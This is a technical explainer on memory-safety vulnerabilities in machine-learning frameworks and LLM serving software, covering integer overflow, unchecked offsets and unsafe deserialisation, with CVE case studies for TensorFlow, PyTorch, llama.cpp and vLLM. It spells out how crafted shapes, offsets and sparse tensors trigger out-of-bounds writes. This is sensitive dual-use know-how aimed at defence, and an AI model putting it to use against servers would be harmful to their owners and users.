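Before a kernel can write its output, it has to allocate memory for it, and it finds the amount by multiplying the dimensions. An *integer overflow* happens when the result of such a calculation is too large for its integer type. Suppose a kernel stores the number of elements as an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295, and the output has 65,536 rows and 65,537 columns:

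65,536 × 65,537 = 4,295,032,832

4,295,032,832 − 4,294,967,296 = 65,536

The integer keeps only the remainder after division by 2³² (4,294,967,296), so the kernel counts 65,536 elements. At four bytes each, it allocates 262,144 bytes for data that needs about 17.2 GB. The first row alone has 65,537 elements, so the kernel writes the last one out of bounds, with 65,535 rows still to write.

Converting the element count to bytes requires a second multiplication, which can overflow even when the first does not. A count of 1,073,741,824 fits in 32 bits, but that many four-byte elements need 4,294,967,296 bytes, which wraps to 0.

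Using 64-bit integers makes accidental overflow very unlikely but does not stop an attacker. The largest signed 64-bit value is about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, far more elements than any computer could store, but an attacker can write large numbers in a shape without storing the elements. *CVE-2021-41197* (2021), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, explains that TensorFlow let a tensor have many dimensions, each as large as the caller liked, although their product had to fit in 64 bits.

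TensorFlow's `SpaceToBatchND` cuts an input such as an image into blocks and moves their contents into the first dimension, so the output's first dimension is the input's first dimension multiplied by every block size. NVD's *CVE-2022-29203* describes an integer overflow in this operator, where the code used the overflowed result to allocate the output. The example in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3344* has an input whose first dimension is 10 and two block sizes of about −1.9 billion each.

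A negative block size makes no sense, but the product of the two here is positive. That product, about 3.5 × 10¹⁸, fits in 64 bits until it is multiplied by 10, which makes it overflow. A check that the product was positive would have accepted this input, so the code needs to check each block size separately, as well as the final multiplication. The overflow made an assertion fail, which crashed the program before it could use an undersized buffer.

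A check for overflow can use division:

```cpp
if (cols != 0 && rows > max_count / cols) return error;
```

In the 32-bit example, `max_count / cols` is exactly 65,535, so the kernel rejects 65,536 rows. The check has to come before the multiplication. Signed integer overflow is itself undefined behaviour, so checking the result afterwards is too late. Unsigned integers wrap around by definition, so the undefined behaviour in the 32-bit example begins only when the kernel accesses memory past the end of its buffer.

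### Narrowing from 64 to 32 bits

A program can also calculate a size correctly and then corrupt it by copying it into a smaller integer. If 64-bit code stores a count of 4,295,032,832 in an unsigned 32-bit variable, the count becomes 65,536. In a signed 32-bit variable, 3,000,000,000 becomes −1,294,967,296. C++ allows these conversions and often performs them implicitly. Lai and colleagues give CVE-2019-16778 as a typical case, in which a conversion from 64 to 32 bits caused a heap buffer overflow in TensorFlow.

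In *GPU-Fuzz*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a more recent case in PyTorch's transposed convolution, an operator that can enlarge an image. They used an input of 10 × 40,000 × 2 and a stride of 200, which is extreme but allowed. The code counted the elements in 64 bits, then converted the count to 32 bits to decide how many GPU *threads* to start. Each thread runs the same kernel on its own part of the data. The kernel then wrote out of bounds.

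Li and colleagues attribute this to the shortened count, which made the code start too few threads. That can't be the whole explanation, because too few threads would leave some of the output unwritten rather than cause a write past its end. The invalid address was before the nearest valid block of memory, so perhaps another 32-bit value in the calculation had become negative.

Narrowing an index to 32 bits can also defeat a bounds check. Index 4,294,967,301 becomes 5, which is a valid row of the 1,000-row table. If the program checks the 32-bit copy but calculates the address from the 64-bit original, the kernel reads about a terabyte beyond the table.

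### Division by zero

Kernels divide by strides, block sizes and the number of channels per group. On the x86 processors in most servers, dividing an integer by zero usually stops the program with the message "Floating point exception", even though no floating-point number is involved. ARM processors, which most phones use, normally return 0 instead, so the program continues with a wrong value.

Arch Linux's security tracker entry *CVE-2021-29597* describes a model that sets a block size to 0 in TensorFlow Lite's version of `SpaceToBatchND`. TensorFlow's advisories for 2021 and 2022 also include several cases of division by zero in convolutions, one of the most common operations in image models. In one case, the filters had size zero.

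Checking the arguments for zero is not always enough, because a divisor may come from an earlier calculation. For example, an operator that splits 3 channels into 4 groups gets 3 ÷ 4 = 0 channels per group in integer arithmetic. Neither argument is zero, but the next line of code may divide by the result.

### NaN converted to an integer

Floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part, follow different rules. Dividing one by zero normally gives infinity, or the special value *NaN* ("not a number") for 0 ÷ 0. These values usually don't cause memory errors until a kernel converts one to an integer and uses it as a position. The C++ conversion drops the fractional part, and its behaviour is undefined if the result doesn't fit in the integer type, which is always the case for NaN.

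TensorFlow's `crop_and_resize` cuts boxes out of images, and callers give the corners as floating-point numbers. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-15266*, when a caller supplied a very large value, the CPU kernel received it as NaN, the next operation on it was undefined behaviour, and the program later crashed with a segmentation fault. *CVE-2020-15266* from the security company Fluid Attacks gives the advisory's title as "Float cast overflow undefined behavior", so the undefined step was the conversion to an integer. It isn't clear how a large number became NaN. Possibly a multiplication made it infinite and the kernel then multiplied infinity by 0.

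NaN is awkward because it can pass a bounds check that looks complete. Every test of whether NaN is less than, greater than or equal to something is false. The first line below therefore accepts NaN, while the second rejects it:

```cpp
if (y < 0 || y > height - 1) return error;
if (!(y >= 0 && y <= height - 1)) return error;
```

The two lines do the same thing for ordinary numbers, so a test without NaN would not reveal the difference. In 2022, TensorFlow also disclosed that a histogram function crashed when it received NaN values.

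### Reachable assertions

TensorFlow's `CHECK` macro is an assertion that, unlike `DCHECK`, remains active in release builds. If an attacker's input can make a `CHECK` fail, that `CHECK` is a *reachable assertion* (CWE-617).

NVD's *CVE-2022-35934* describes a crash in `tf.reshape`, which gives the elements of a tensor a new shape, and attributes it to an overflow in the number of elements. However, the shape that triggers the crash, given in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2022-35934*, has 255 dimensions that are all zero, so their product, the number of elements, is also zero. TensorFlow allows a tensor at most 254 dimensions, so the number of dimensions seems a more likely cause. If so, checking only the number of elements would not have prevented the crash.

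The advisory calls this another instance of the November 2021 flaw that CIRCL describes. When a multiplication of dimensions overflowed, a helper function returned a negative number, which made most TensorFlow code fail a `CHECK`. Newer code returns an error to its caller instead. The developers found the same pattern in `SpaceToBatchND` in May 2022 and in `tf.reshape` that September, almost a year after they had described the general problem.

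Of TensorFlow's 170 advisories for 2022, 58 mention a `CHECK` failure (a failed assertion) in the title. Such a failure can crash a service but does not by itself expose its memory, so the total of 170 overstates how many ways attackers had to read data or take over a machine.

### How many flaws come from missing validation

Lai and colleagues tried to measure how often unvalidated arguments cause vulnerabilities. They took 443 CVEs for five projects (TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe) and searched the projects' GitHub pages for other security fixes up to 10 January 2023, using terms such as "crash", "overflow", "divide by zero" and "out of bounds". Two of the researchers then read the code and discussions and classified each case independently. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After they settled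 the remaining disagreements, they had 3,049 vulnerabilities.

Among the flaws that Lai and colleagues considered specific to deep learning, 68.95% came from failing to validate a property of a tensor, such as its size, rank or type. Another 28.03% came from failing to validate a parameter of the algorithm, such as the batch size or filter size. Together these make up almost 97%, and Lai and colleagues conclude that validating both could prevent nearly all problems related to deep learning.

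Unvalidated algorithm parameters account for 28.03% of the deep-learning flaws but only 9.65% of the whole collection. These percentages suggest that there are roughly 1,050 deep-learning flaws, about a third of the total. The whole collection includes memory leaks, most of which shape checks would not prevent.

The categories also influenced the result. Lai and colleagues wrote their own list of deep-learning weaknesses, arranged by concepts such as tensor, algorithm and hardware, and its largest entries are failures to validate something. Under this list, a flaw is likely to count as specific to deep learning because it involves an unchecked tensor, which helps explain why unchecked tensors dominate that group.

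The search was also more likely to find a repair if its author described it as added validation, because the search terms included "validation" and "shape check". Words like "crash" and "abort" would also bring in ordinary bugs that no attacker could use, although the manual review should have removed some of these.

TensorFlow accounted for 2,154 of the 3,049 cases (71%), and PyTorch for only 217. The researchers also tuned their search terms on TensorFlow's security advisories, whose titles often contain the words "missing validation". The study is good evidence that unchecked arguments were a very common cause of flaws in TensorFlow up to the start of 2023. It is much weaker evidence about PyTorch, and its exact percentages shouldn't be applied to any other framework.

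Shiri Harzevili and colleagues studied a more balanced sample of 527 bugs in checks, 306 from TensorFlow and 221 from PyTorch, repaired between September 2016 and December 2023. The check was missing in 320 cases, wrong in 102 and incomplete in 63. Most of the rest were misleading error messages. The most common cause, with 237 cases, was an edge case, meaning an input at or beyond the limit of what the developers had planned for. Tensor types and other types came second, with 64. Because the researchers looked only for bugs in checks, their data can't be used to work out what share of all bugs these represent.

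The sample suggests that the two frameworks fail differently. The bug crashed the program in 65% of the TensorFlow cases but only 35% of the PyTorch cases, where unexpected behaviour was more common. One reason may be that PyTorch's usual check raises an exception that Python can catch, while TensorFlow's `CHECK` ends the process.

Newer counts mostly cover the wider range of software around language models. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) attributes 67 CVEs, 12.7% of its collection, to nine training frameworks, and finds mainly memory corruption and poor resource handling there. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) finds a peak in 2021, which it attributes to TensorFlow and other core packages, and counts 46 null pointer errors among 121 types of vulnerability.

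*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 GitHub advisories. The largest group is injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as code or as a command, and code injection alone appears 24 times. This does not mean that kernels now check their arguments, because packages that pass text between models and other programs have many openings for injection and often little native code of their own. A company that runs such a package on top of PyTorch is exposed to both injection and missing argument checks.

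### Why tensor code is prone to these mistakes

The arguments of an operator depend on each other. In a convolution, a small filter slides across the input, and the height of the output is

H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

where H_in is the height of the input, P the padding added at each edge, D the spacing between the filter's elements, K the height of the filter and S the stride, here the distance the filter moves at each step. (This is a different use of the word from the strides that locate elements in memory.) With H_in = 128, P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, the output height is 126.

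Several of the bug classes can occur in this line. If S is 0, the kernel divides by zero. A huge P causes an overflow. With no padding and a filter of height 200, the result is −71, and a program that converts this to an unsigned integer gets an enormous size. A filter of height 200 is fine for a larger image, so the programmer has to check the arguments in combination as well as separately. A framework has hundreds of operators. Li and colleagues needed 45 such rules to describe 13 operators, and two of the researchers took about a month to extract the rules from the documentation and compare results.

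Most operators also have more than one kernel. There may be separate kernels for CPUs, GPUs, phones, microcontrollers and reduced-precision numbers, and TensorFlow's XLA compiler produces further versions. If each kernel does its own checking, developers can fix one and forget another. In 2022 TensorFlow disclosed an out-of-bounds read in the TensorFlow Lite version of `Gather_nd`, then another in the microcontroller version. Six of TensorFlow's 20 advisories for 2023 mention XLA in the title. The overflow in `SpaceToBatchND`, by contrast, was in every version of the operator, both handwritten and compiled.

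A check may also run in one execution mode but not another. In *graph mode*, TensorFlow collects a program's operators into a graph before running them, and can work out many of the shapes in advance. In *eager mode*, it runs each operator as soon as Python calls it. A kernel that relies on the graph-building stage to reject bad shapes has no protection if a caller can skip that stage. This probably happened with `TensorListScatter`. TensorFlow disclosed a failed assertion in this operator in 2022, and another "in eager mode" later that year.

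How often this happens is uncertain. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues attribute only 12 of the 527 bugs they studied to the mode of execution. The code that works out shapes in advance has also had flaws, including an out-of-bounds read for `ReverseSequence` and an integer overflow for `Dequantize`. A kernel should therefore check everything its memory accesses depend on, even when an earlier stage is supposed to have checked it.

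### What an out-of-bounds access does on a GPU

GPU kernels need one more check that has no close equivalent in a simple CPU loop. A GPU starts threads in blocks of equal size. To process 1,000 elements in blocks of 256 threads, it needs four blocks, or 1,024 threads. The last 24 threads have no element to work on, so the kernel has to compare each thread's index with the number of elements and stop the extra threads. Li and colleagues found that miscalculated block counts and faulty boundary checks were common causes of bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle.

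If a thread does go out of bounds, the program may keep running without an error. Seven of the 13 bugs that Li and colleagues reported were invalid memory accesses. Five of those seven caused no visible error, and only NVIDIA's memory-checking tool revealed them. One likely reason is that frameworks reserve large areas of GPU memory and divide them among many tensors, so an access just outside one tensor often falls inside another and the hardware reports no error. When an address is outside all of the reserved memory, the GPU does report an error, but usually some time after the faulty kernel started, and the process generally has to restart before it can use the GPU again.

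*Hacking Neural Networks* (2019) points out that an attacker who can overflow the memory for an input image can overwrite the model, which may be stored next to the image. Data stays on the GPU after a kernel finishes, until the program clears or frees it. A single bad request could therefore change the answers that every later user receives, until someone reloads the weights. Python's bounds checks don't apply to the GPU code that Python calls.

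Attackers may also be able to change what the GPU runs. On a CPU, the operating system normally prevents a program from writing to memory that holds its own instructions. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that GPUs lack this protection, so an out-of-bounds write could alter a kernel's instructions. Each thread also has private memory containing return addresses, which determine where the thread continues after a function ends. An overflow there could redirect the thread.

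Researchers have known about this danger for over a decade, but most of the evidence comes from demonstrations. *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* (2015) showed that overflows in programs written with CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, could overwrite data and function pointers on the latest NVIDIA GPUs of the time, but said it had not exposed any concrete threat. *CuFuzz* (2026) reports out-of-bounds writes in several GPU programs, including one for matrix multiplication, and suggests that attackers could use them to redirect execution, though no one carried out such an attack on a real service.

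GPU memory protection is still largely a research subject. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests for comparing proposed defences across different kinds of GPU memory. It cites a 2026 paper on an attack from the GPU on the host computer's memory, so a bug in a GPU kernel may affect more than the GPU.

Some of the missing checks take little time, even for GPU code. The program that starts a kernel runs on the CPU, where it can read the shapes of the tensors and compare them before the GPU does any work. The values inside a tensor are harder to check. If the indices are already in GPU memory, the CPU has to wait for the GPU and copy them back, which slows the program down, so programmers either add a check inside the kernel or leave the check out. A serving engine can avoid this delay for the token numbers in a prompt by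 checking them before it copies them to the GPU.

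## Checking model files and network requests

A kernel can check every index and still read out of bounds if a tensor's shape doesn't match the memory behind it, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-row table whose file supplied only 900 rows. Other code has to catch the mismatch while it has access to both the declared shape and the actual data. That code is the loader for a model file, and the serving engine's request decoder for a tensor that a client sends over the network.

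### What a loader has to check

GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, was designed to hold weights and metadata, with no Python code. SonarSource (2025), which makes code analysis tools, described the start of the format in a conference talk. A file begins with the letters "GGUF", a four-byte version number (currently 3) and an eight-byte count of the tensors. Next come a count of the metadata entries, the entries themselves, a description of each tensor, and the tensor data. Each description gives the tensor's name, number of dimensions, dimensions, element type and offset (its position within the data section).

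The loader relies on these numbers before it reads any weights.

| What the file declares | What the loader does with it | The check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tensors or metadata entries | allocates a list of that length | the rest of the file could hold that many |
| Length of a string | allocates memory and reads that many bytes | within a fixed limit and within the bytes that remain |
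| Element type | looks up the size of an element | the type is on the list of known types |
| Number of dimensions | reads that many sizes | no more than the software supports (four in llama.cpp) |
| Dimensions | multiplies them | none is negative and the product fits its integer type |
| Alignment | rounds positions up to a multiple of it | a power of two below a sensible limit |
| Offset | finds the start of the tensor | the whole tensor lies inside the data section |

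A loader can easily check a file's tensor count against the file's size. A tensor's description in GGUF takes at least 24 bytes, even with an empty name and no dimensions, so a file of 1,000,000 bytes can't describe more than 41,666 tensors. A loader that rejects higher counts won't allocate a list for billions of tensors that don't exist.

Element types are harder to check because many GGUF files hold *quantised* weights, which use fewer bits than the originals, and llama.cpp stores these in blocks. In one common type, a block of 32 weights shares a scaling factor and takes 18 bytes. The loader calculates the size of a row by dividing the number of weights by the block size and multiplying by the bytes per block, so a row of 64 weights takes 36 bytes. Row lengths for this type must therefore be multiples of 32. If the loader looks up an unknown type and gets a block size of 0, it divides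 by zero.

### The offset check

Suppose the data section is 1,000,000 bytes long. The obvious way to check that a tensor lies inside it is to add the tensor's size to its offset:

```cpp
if (offset + size > data_size) return error;   // can wrap around
```

The offset and size are both unsigned 64-bit integers, and the file's author chose the offset. If the offset is 2⁶⁴ − 64 and the size is 128, the true sum is 2⁶⁴ + 64, but the integer keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴, which is 64. Since 64 is less than 1,000,000, the loader accepts the tensor, even though its declared position is about 18 billion gigabytes into the file. When the loader adds the same offset to the address of the data, the result typically wraps around too and falls 64 bytes before the data section, so half of the tensor lies outside it.

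The form that holds uses subtraction:

```cpp
if (offset > data_size || size > data_size - offset) return error;
```

The first comparison rejects the bad offset. It also makes the subtraction safe, because `data_size - offset` can't go below zero when the offset is no larger than the data section. Without the first comparison, the subtraction would wrap around to 1,000,064, and the loader would accept the tensor because 128 is smaller.

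This check works only if `data_size` and `size` are both correct. The loader has to calculate `data_size` from the actual length of the file, since a figure in the header could be false. It also has to calculate `size` without an overflow, using the division test from the previous section for each multiplication.

### Documented flaws in GGUF loaders

The llama.cpp developers have had to fix this arithmetic repeatedly. In January 2024, the security researcher Neil Archibald reported that the library performed "insufficient validation on the input file" and could corrupt memory while reading it. Willison writes in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* that patches followed within six days.

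OSV's *llama.cpp Vulnerable to Buffer Overflow via Malicious GGUF Model* describes a narrowing error from the next year, in a function that copies a token's text into a buffer. Before copying, the function converted the text's length to a signed 32-bit integer and compared it with the buffer's length. A length above 2,147,483,647 became negative, so any buffer seemed big enough, and the function then copied the full original length.

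A limit on string length in the loader protects later code that stores the length as a signed 32-bit integer. llama.cpp now limits strings in GGUF files to 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte. That is a lot for a single token, but half the length at which the 32-bit value turns negative.

In July 2025 the project disclosed an integer overflow in the main function that reads a GGUF file, which OSV's *Integer Overflow in GGUF Parser can lead to Heap Out-of-Bounds Read/Write* (2025) gives a severity score of 8.9. The repair missed some places, and *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes an overflow that remained in the same function. The loader allocated too small a buffer and then wrote at least 528 bytes from the file past the buffer's end. Another overflow came between these two, in the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33298*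 explains that certain dimensions made this function return a size far below the true one, and the loader's memory check passed because it relied on that wrong size.

Other programs that read GGUF files have to make the same checks. trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* reports that Ollama, a program for running models locally, used the file's own description of a tensor to decide how much memory to read. The loader then read past the real data and copied parts of the heap into a new model file that could be sent off the machine. Ollama's developers fixed this in version 0.17.1.

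*Security Advisory* (2026), a message to the public oss-security mailing list, reports six further weaknesses in llama.cpp's GGUF code. One is that the Python reader had no limit on the number of dimensions, whereas the C++ loader rejects more than four. A file with a false dimension count could make the Python reader try to read about 32 GB. People use the Python tools to inspect and convert files, so they may well open a suspicious file with the weaker reader.

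The rest of the list deserves some caution, partly because the writer published it on the day of the discovery, before the developers could respond. The flaw labelled "critical" is a missing upper limit on the alignment. To round a position up, the code adds the alignment minus one and clears the low bits, so position 100 with an alignment of 32 becomes 128. On 32-bit systems that addition can wrap around. According to the message, any alignment of 65,536 or more is dangerous, but at 65,536 the addition wraps around only if the position is already within 64 KB of the 4 GB limit. The writer also proposes to "harden" the existing check against division by a zero block size, which suggests that the loader already had some protection. The proposed limits of 4 to 1,048,576 for the alignment and 64 MB for strings are still sensible.

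### The ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities from DEF CON

*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp that the two researchers, from the security company Cyera, presented at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2026. They examined three boundaries: calls from Android apps into the native library, requests to the server, and the metadata in GGUF files. Consistent with the table above, they warn that code can read or write out of bounds if it relies on the shapes, counts and types declared in the metadata without checking them against the length of the actual data.

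Several of the ten are arithmetic errors of this kind. Two involve files that the server writes itself, rather than model files. A language model's *KV cache* holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, and llama.cpp's server can save this cache to a directory and restore it later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) says the restoring code multiplied a cell count from the file to get the size of a write, without checking for overflow or comparing the result with the buffer's size. OSV's *llama.cpp b4882-b8487 Out-of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure* describes a sequence number in the saved file that was too large for the array it referred to. The server read past the end of the array and wrote some of the data there, including memory addresses, to its log.

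Either attack requires write access to the directory. The checks were probably missing because developers might reasonably expect a program's own saved files to be well formed. The owner of a service should add saved state to the list of inputs, with "anyone who can write to the directory" in the second column.

NVD's *CVE-2026-43627* describes unchecked multiplications in `llama_batch_init`, the function that allocates space for a batch of tokens. The numbers come from the program that calls the library. An application that uses fixed values is safe, but one that takes them from a request has to check them first. Another of the ten is an integer underflow in a sampler, a component that helps choose the next token. In an underflow, a subtraction goes below zero and may wrap around to a huge number. MITRE's *CVE-2026-43628* includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which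 recorded no exploitation as of 7 August and judged that attackers could not easily automate an attack. The two highest-profile findings differ in that individually valid requests can trigger them if they arrive as the server unloads an idle model.

The researchers had trouble getting the flaws fixed. By their account, they reported the batch flaw in July 2025, and the project closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026, six days before it narrowed its security policy. The maintainers may have considered the function's arguments the caller's responsibility, but their own explanation is missing. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, had not assigned CVE numbers after months of follow-up, so the researchers went to the company VulnCheck, which assigned them in May 2026. Five of the ten flaws were still present when Tokarev and Itach tested build b9445 on 1 June, and the researchers published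 their own patches for these.

The official NVD and INCIBE records list the batch flaw and the cache-size flaw as affecting builds up to b9058, but Tokarev and Itach found both in b9445. Build b9058 was presumably the newest when the records were written. Someone running b9200 would wrongly conclude from them that their build was safe.

### A check that disappeared: CVE-2025-62164

A serving engine that accepts tensors over the network has to validate every request, just as a loader has to validate a model file. The vLLM flaw that let network input reach PyTorch's `to_dense` operator is the clearest example, because an existing check had stopped running.

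Clients that send ready-made embeddings *serialise* the tensor, or convert it to bytes, and vLLM converts the bytes back into a tensor. OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) reproduces the code for this second step. The code loaded the data with PyTorch's restricted loader, used a Python assertion to check that the result was a tensor of one of three floating-point types, and then called `to_dense` to expand it. (Python skips assertions when it runs with its optimisation option, so they are poorly suited to security checks.) The code did not check the positions inside a sparse tensor.

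Suppose a client declares a shape of 4 × 64. The `to_dense` operator allocates space for 256 elements, numbered 0 to 255, and copies each value to its position. A value at row 4, column 0 goes to element 4 × 64 + 0 = 256, which is just past the end. The client chooses both the position and the value, so it has some control over where the write lands and what it contains. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164* lists this as a "write-what-where condition", along with improper input validation, unsafe deserialisation and out-of-bounds write.

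PyTorch has a check that would reject such a tensor. According to vLLM's advisory, `torch.load` stopped running it by default in PyTorch 2.8.0, so programs must now enable it explicitly. A second advisory, OSV's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026), reports that the check has been off by default since about version 2.0 for speed. Both could be right if PyTorch left the check off for sparse tensors in general from 2.0 but kept running it on loaded files until 2.8.0.

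The first vulnerable version of vLLM is 0.10.2. If the first advisory is right about the date, an upgrade of PyTorch would have been enough to introduce the flaw, even with no change to vLLM's own loading code. A reviewer who read only the changes to vLLM would have found nothing to object to, and the service would have worked normally because honest clients send valid tensors.

vLLM had relied on a check in another project's code without recording that it did so. There are two practical defences against this. A program can request the check explicitly wherever it needs it, so that a new default makes no difference. Its developers can also keep a test that sends an invalid tensor and passes only if the server refuses it. Such a test would have failed on the first run with the new version of PyTorch. Reading the release notes of every dependency is a weaker defence, since a note about faster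 loading may not look like a security change.

The flaw took longer to repair than the earlier account of the two checks suggests. According to the second advisory, the first response, in version 0.11.1, only switched the embeddings feature off by default, so servers that turned it on remained exposed. VulnCheck's *vLLM* adds that the embeddings of images and other media lacked the same check until version 0.13.0. The problem with a setting shared by the whole process came next. NixOS's *vLLM* shows that a single request could trigger it, because vLLM loaded the parts of a request in parallel and two embeddings could interfere with each other.

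Sources disagree on whether an attacker needs an account. vLLM's advisory refers to "all users with access to this API" and bases its severity score on an attacker with low-level privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the path as "unauthenticated" but gives the same score on the same basis. An attacker needs a key if the owner has set an API key that covers the address in question. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the server can send embeddings. Removing the privilege requirement raises the CVSS score from 8.8 to 9.8, so the owner of an open server should use the higher number.

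### When the safe loader corrupts memory: CVE-2026-24747

Many PyTorch checkpoints use *pickle*, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and some of these instructions import and call functions. Loading a pickle file in the ordinary way therefore runs any code its author put in it. The format is designed to work this way, so checking shapes and offsets does not make an untrusted pickle file safe.

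PyTorch's `weights_only=True` option is meant to stop model files from calling arbitrary functions. It uses a restricted loader that follows the file's instructions but allows only a short list of functions and types. CVE-2026-24747 is a flaw in this loader. An attacker could corrupt memory using only permitted instructions when the loader did not check what it was applying them to. OSV lists two missing checks.

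One vulnerability involved the instruction that stores an item in a dictionary. The loader restricted which functions a model file could call, but did not check that each instruction had the right kind of operand. A file could therefore apply this instruction to an object that was not a dictionary, which could corrupt the heap.

The other missing check is the one from the 900-row example. A checkpoint records the number of elements in a block of storage separately from the data, and the loader did not check that the two matched. A tensor's shape could therefore be consistent with the recorded number even though its storage was too short.

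PyTorch fixed both in version 2.10.0, and the advisory lists every earlier version as affected. The restricted loader is still much safer than the ordinary one, because a file has to exploit a memory error to run code instead of simply running it. An owner who accepts checkpoints from strangers should use the restricted loader, but should still isolate the process that loads them.

A developer can fix a memory error by adding a check, but if a format allows the sender to specify code, the developer has to replace the format or accept data only from trusted senders. LMCache, a program that stores and shares KV caches for serving engines, had the second kind of problem in October 2026. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) describes unsafe deserialisation of messages between LMCache's processes, which let anyone who could reach the port run code without an account. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical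 LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that there was no fix, while OffSeq lists 0.5.6 as the first unaffected version.

### Zero elements and no bounds check: CVE-2026-137567

llama.cpp's RPC server receives descriptions of tensors over the network from the machines it computes for. Each description says where in the server's memory the tensor's data is. The server therefore has to confirm that the data lies inside a buffer it has allocated, much as a loader confirms that a tensor lies inside a file.

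ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives the official description of a flaw in that check, published on 26 November 2026. A client could ask the server to copy one tensor into another, and if the destination had zero elements, the server could write outside its buffers. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the server skipped the bounds check for such a tensor. The server still copied data to the tensor's address, and the number of bytes presumably came from the source tensor, which was not empty. The check may have seemed unnecessary because an empty tensor occupies no memory and so can't itself be out of bounds.

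A developer can fix code like this by making it do nothing when the destination is empty, or by making it check the address and size of every copy, including the number of bytes it is about to write. The bug arises when the code skips the check but still makes the copy. To find this pattern, a reviewer can look at each condition that bypasses a check and ask whether it also bypasses the operation the check protects.

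The same server had a similar flaw earlier in 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159*, the server skipped all bounds checks when the field that identifies a tensor's buffer was 0, so a client could read and write the process's memory. The developers fixed this in build b8492 by rejecting that value. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-78147*, the server still did not validate the type of operation or its parameters after this fix. The issue on GitHub closed automatically because nobody responded. The zero-element flaw affects builds from b11450 until the fix in b12658, so it apparently entered the code after the earlier fix.

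An earlier and more thorough change, llama.cpp's *fix(rpc): Improve input validation and error handling*, made the server check that each tensor's element type was valid before using it. It also replaced several assertions with ordinary errors, so that a malformed message would no longer stop the process. But the later reachable assertion in this server, which a tensor's dimensions can trigger, shows that the work was incomplete.

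The November flaw has a severity score of 9.3 on version 4 of the CVSS scale, and Faisal gives 9.8, probably on version 3. Both scores are for a server at its most exposed. The flaw does not affect anyone who has never started llama.cpp's RPC server, which the project's documentation already called "fragile and insecure". Running the server on an internal network may not protect it, because these networks are often less private than their owners think. No exploitation had been reported when the flaw became public.

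### Requests that use up the memory

A request can be valid in every field and still shut down a server by using too much memory. Many language model services have an option called `n`, which sets how many alternative answers to produce for the same prompt. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2298* (2026), vLLM checked the structure of each request but set no upper limit on `n`, so a single request with an enormous value could exhaust the server's memory. The flaw affected every version from 0.1.0 until 0.19.0, which fixed it.

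vLLM's own advisory, OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528* (2026), points out that the attack bypasses the usual defences against overload. Limits on bandwidth or on the number of requests don't help against one small request, and adding more GPUs does not help either, because the damage happens in the software that manages requests. No memory error is involved, and C++ and Python programs are equally vulnerable. The advisory also repeats the confusion about accounts. Its text refers to an unauthenticated attacker, but the score of 6.5 assumes that the attacker has some privileges.

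The fix is to set a maximum value and have the server enforce it before allocating any memory. vLLM limited audio clips to 30 seconds, but it applied this limit only after decoding the whole file. Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of another of the project's advisories, describes a compressed recording of about 8.7 hours that met the limit on upload size. Decoding it produced about 5.7 GB of data, 232 times the size of the upload, and a further copy brought peak memory use to almost 15 GB.

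Choosing the maximum is harder than adding the check, because some legitimate users need large requests. As a starting point, an owner can divide the machine's available memory by the number of requests it should handle at once. With 60 GB available and 20 simultaneous requests, for example, the limit would be about 3 GB per request.

### Injection and deserialisation in packages around language models

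*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* counts the weakness types in 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, selected with keywords such as "llm", "vllm" and "langchain". Unsafe deserialisation is nearly as common in them as code injection, the most common type.

| Weakness | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
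| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 19 |
| Access to files outside the permitted directory (CWE-22) | 18 |
| Inefficient regular expressions (CWE-1333) | 14 |
| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | 12 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 11 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 |

The study found no new type of coding error specific to language models. No type of memory error is among the ten most common types, so none appeared more than 11 times. This is partly because the CWE catalogue splits memory errors into many types, such as out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes and integer overflows.

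The selection of advisories matters more, because the data include no registry for C++ and so would mostly miss flaws in llama.cpp itself. Python's package registry accounts for 162 advisories and JavaScript's for 96, and the rest come from registries for Go, PHP, Rust and Java. Another 35 advisories concern packages that have little to do with language models and were included only because they matched a keyword.

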